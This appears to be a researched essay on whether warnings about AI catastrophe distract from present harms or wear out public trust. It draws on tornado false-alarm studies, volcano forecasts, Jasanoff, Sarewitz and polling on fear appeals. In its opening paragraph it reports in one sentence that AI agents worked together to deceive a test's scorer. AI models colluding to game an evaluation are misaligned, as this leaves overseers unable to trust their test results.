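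Critics who call catastrophe narratives a distraction also assume that the danger does not deserve the attention. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argued this openly, saying that neither strategic misalignment nor self-improving AI had appeared in sixty years of speculation. Within a year, OpenAI's agents had worked together to deceive the scorer of a test, and METR had estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Someone who thinks these are early signs of a real danger will think hearings about it are worth the time.

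### What the headline experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument on individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

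The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people considered more likely than existential ones. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, suggesting some distraction. That difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment.

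This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about institutions. Participants rated each danger separately, so they could worry about all of them, but committees have limited time and foundations have limited money, so they have to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. Answering them would require counting hearings, grants and staff over several years and estimating what would have happened without the catastrophe narratives. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

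### Crying wolf about tornadoes

American tornado warnings are useful for studying loss of trust because there are many of them, about three-quarters are false, and that share, called the false-alarm ratio, varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29 per cent more people than otherwise expected and injured 14 to 32 per cent more.

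Casualty figures cannot show whether people ignored the warnings, so Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked residents of warned counties what they had done, within a month of each event. Each extra ten percentage points in a county's false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that were false, lowered the odds that a resident took any protective action by about 18 per cent. Yet residents of counties with higher ratios did not think they had more false alarms than other people. Almost two-thirds of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false.

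Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether residents took shelter or other precautions. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. The counties' average ratio was about 87 per cent, so the surveys cannot show what would happen if reliable warnings in a place became unreliable.

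Both surveys are evidence against the idea that people keep track of false alarms and gradually lose faith in warnings. False alarms might still affect people's habits without anyone noticing, or counties with many false alarms might differ in some way that the researchers did not measure. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues found in 2015 that trust in the National Weather Service fell both after false alarms and after tornadoes it had failed to predict. Simmons and Sutter calculated that the service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

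### From tornadoes to rare disasters

These findings apply poorly to warnings about the end of civilisation. Tornado warnings come from the same agency each time, people learn within hours whether a warning was right, and each household decides for itself whether to take shelter. Warnings of famine, nuclear war and AI takeover come from different people, decades can pass before anyone knows whether they were right, and it is mostly governments that have to act on them.

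Volcanoes are a closer comparison, because eruptions are rare and evacuations are expensive. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts two cases. The area around La Soufrière on Guadeloupe was evacuated in 1976, and people later judged the decision justified although no major eruption followed. At Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia in 1985, a failure to warn people in time led to lasting criticism, and some 23,000 people died. The paper argues that trust suffers most when people take an alert as a definite prediction, and that forecasters who are open about their uncertainty can keep their credibility. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) gives similar advice. A few famous eruptions are weak evidence, but they are another reason to prefer conditional warnings and probabilities to Ehrlich's kind of certainty.

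Long-range warnings also leave time to respond in stages. *From El Niño forecasts to proportionate public health action* suggests that health services can act on an uncertain forecast by reviewing their laboratories, which is cheap and useful anyway, but should wait until they are more confident before moving large numbers of staff. People have less reason to feel deceived by a false alarm if it placed little burden on them.

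Critics say that false alarms make people less likely to believe later warnings, but also that alarmists never lose their audience. These claims are hard to reconcile, although each could be true of different people. Some commentators do cite failed prophecies as a reason to doubt warnings about AI. Yet *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) collects polls in which about 60 per cent of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, a figure that had held steady.

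### Who may argue with a forecast?

A forecast can end an argument by turning a question about values into one that only specialists can answer. Jasanoff (2003), in *Technologies of Humility*, calls methods such as risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and climate modelling "technologies of hubris" because governments use them to manage technology even where much is unknown. She finds three weaknesses. The methods focus on what experts already know, which makes the analysis look more complete than it is. They exclude people who cannot state their objections in technical terms, and they present value judgements as objective. They are also poorly suited to handling challenges to their own assumptions. For example, toxicologists have refined their tests of single chemicals, though people encounter many at once.

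Jasanoff wants governments to keep using prediction but add "technologies of humility", meaning regular ways for citizens to help ask what a project is for, whom it will hurt, who benefits and how anyone can know.

Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, argues in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004) that more research can prolong a political dispute, because nature is complicated enough for each side to find sound evidence for the policy it already wants. He compares environmental disputes with the 2000 American presidential election. George W. Bush's certified lead in Florida was 537 votes out of almost six million, and more than 175,000 ballots had gone uncounted because they seemed to show two votes or none. A later newspaper recount found that either candidate could have won, depending on which ballots were treated as valid. Sarewitz imagines giving the problem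 to statisticians, psychologists and engineers, who would have produced many studies and no agreed winner. The Supreme Court ended the dispute 36 days after the election, and most people accepted the result.

He advises arguing about values openly before asking science to help. World Trade Organization rules let countries restrict genetically modified food only if they have scientific evidence of risk. But in many European countries most people told pollsters they would not buy it even if it were safe, cheaper and better for the environment. They disliked the companies, the secrecy and what they expected to happen to European farming. This helps explain why years of reassuring safety studies changed European law so little.

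The comparison with Florida is limited because a court can decide who legally won the presidency, but not whether an AI system will escape control. Sarewitz also accepts that ozone is the best candidate for a dispute that science helped to settle, but he thinks it was unusually easy to settle because one group of chemicals caused the damage and DuPont had substitutes to sell.

The computer scientist Ben Recht applies both arguments to AI in *The Doom Franchise* (November 2026). He argues that charts and simulations give an old kind of apocalyptic belief an "illusory objectivity". He calls scenarios such as *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts", because they draw on what engineers, executives and investors hope to build.

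This last point is useful because a prediction that AI will automate programming partly describes a plan that companies are paying for. Legislators can debate a plan, but may feel they have no choice about a forecast. But Recht goes too far when he says that the companies want a machine god that will either kill people or keep them as pets. He offers no example of a company that wants a machine to kill people, and the group behind *AI 2027* has called for a pause.

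Jasanoff's essay supports him less than he suggests. She wrote mainly about methods governments use to reassure the public, and observed that these methods focus more on well-defined, short-term risks than on vague, long-term ones. By that reasoning, government analysts are more likely to overlook a new kind of catastrophe than to invent one.

### Numbers, and the word "fearmongering"

Numbers can also make a forecaster easier to challenge, as Ehrlich's did. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts how likely various kinds of AI risk were to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. The experts answered once assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they take practical measures. A reader can dispute the choice of experts, the definition of catastrophe or the benefit expected from the safeguards, but a statement that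 AI is terribly dangerous includes no such details to dispute.

But Jasanoff's worry applies here too. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the study gives an average estimate of 21.5 per cent, with a range of 16.9 to 26.4. That range shows how precisely the study measured the experts' average opinion, but many readers will mistake it for a measure of how far that opinion might be from the truth. The British bombing forecasts of the 1930s showed that publishing a number is not enough if nobody examines it.

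People who dismiss warnings can also close a debate. The *Nature* editorial called talk of existential risk "fearmongering" and contrasted it with serious discussion. Huw Price, a philosopher and co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied that the journal could not have had the expertise to be so sure. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had advised against launching because cold weather could damage its seals. One NASA official had told the engineers that he was "appalled" by their recommendation.

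Anyone who names a large enough disaster can abuse Price's principle, as they can any comparison of risk and cost. Price responds that we should listen to experts, but Jasanoff worries about deferring to them. Price has a stronger case against *Nature*, which attacked worried scientists' motives instead of their argument when it suggested they were performing a "magician's sleight of hand".

### Fear, fatalism and action

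Fear influences people up to a point. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on frightening messages, most of them about health. On measures of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, the average person who received such a message scored higher than about 61 per cent of those who did not. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do. This fits the theories summarised in *A Walk in the Park?*, a study of weather-warning apps: people are most likely to follow a warning when they think the threat is serious and believe they can cope with it. One person can stop smoking or go to a shelter, but can do very little about human extinction.

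People can remain anxious about warnings they no longer trust. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the town of Carnation, where a warning siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident now leaves town every Wednesday to avoid the weekly test. She told Nautilus that if the siren sounded again, she would probably panic but still wait to find out whether the alarm was real.

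The best-known evidence on fatalism comes from research on climate change. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Fifty-six per cent agreed that "humanity is doomed", and 45 per cent said their feelings about the climate affected their daily lives. Those who thought their government was failing to respond were more distressed. The survey cannot separate the effect of alarming stories from the effect of the warming itself. It also did not follow people over time, so it does not show whether those who felt doomed gave up or became activists.

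There is less evidence about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them, in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find AI takeover too remote from their own lives. Their test did not compare these explanations. The first is doubtful because Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce a classic effect of reminding people of death, and the paper itself cites the 1983 nuclear war film *The Day After* as an example of successful persuasion. People may simply have thought AI extinction unlikely. The test also came before the break-ins of 2026, and what people say about a message only weakly predicts what they will do.

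Several of these researchers work for groups that want stronger AI rules, and they take the extinction risk seriously. They still recommend campaigning on jobs and children, to create public demand for measures that would also reduce the risk of extinction. If campaigners follow this advice, people worried about extinction will be drawing attention to present harms, which is the reverse of the distraction argument. Voters might then support a rule for one reason while its sponsors wanted it for another, which would make it harder to have the open debate about purposes that Jasanoff and Sarewitz ask for.
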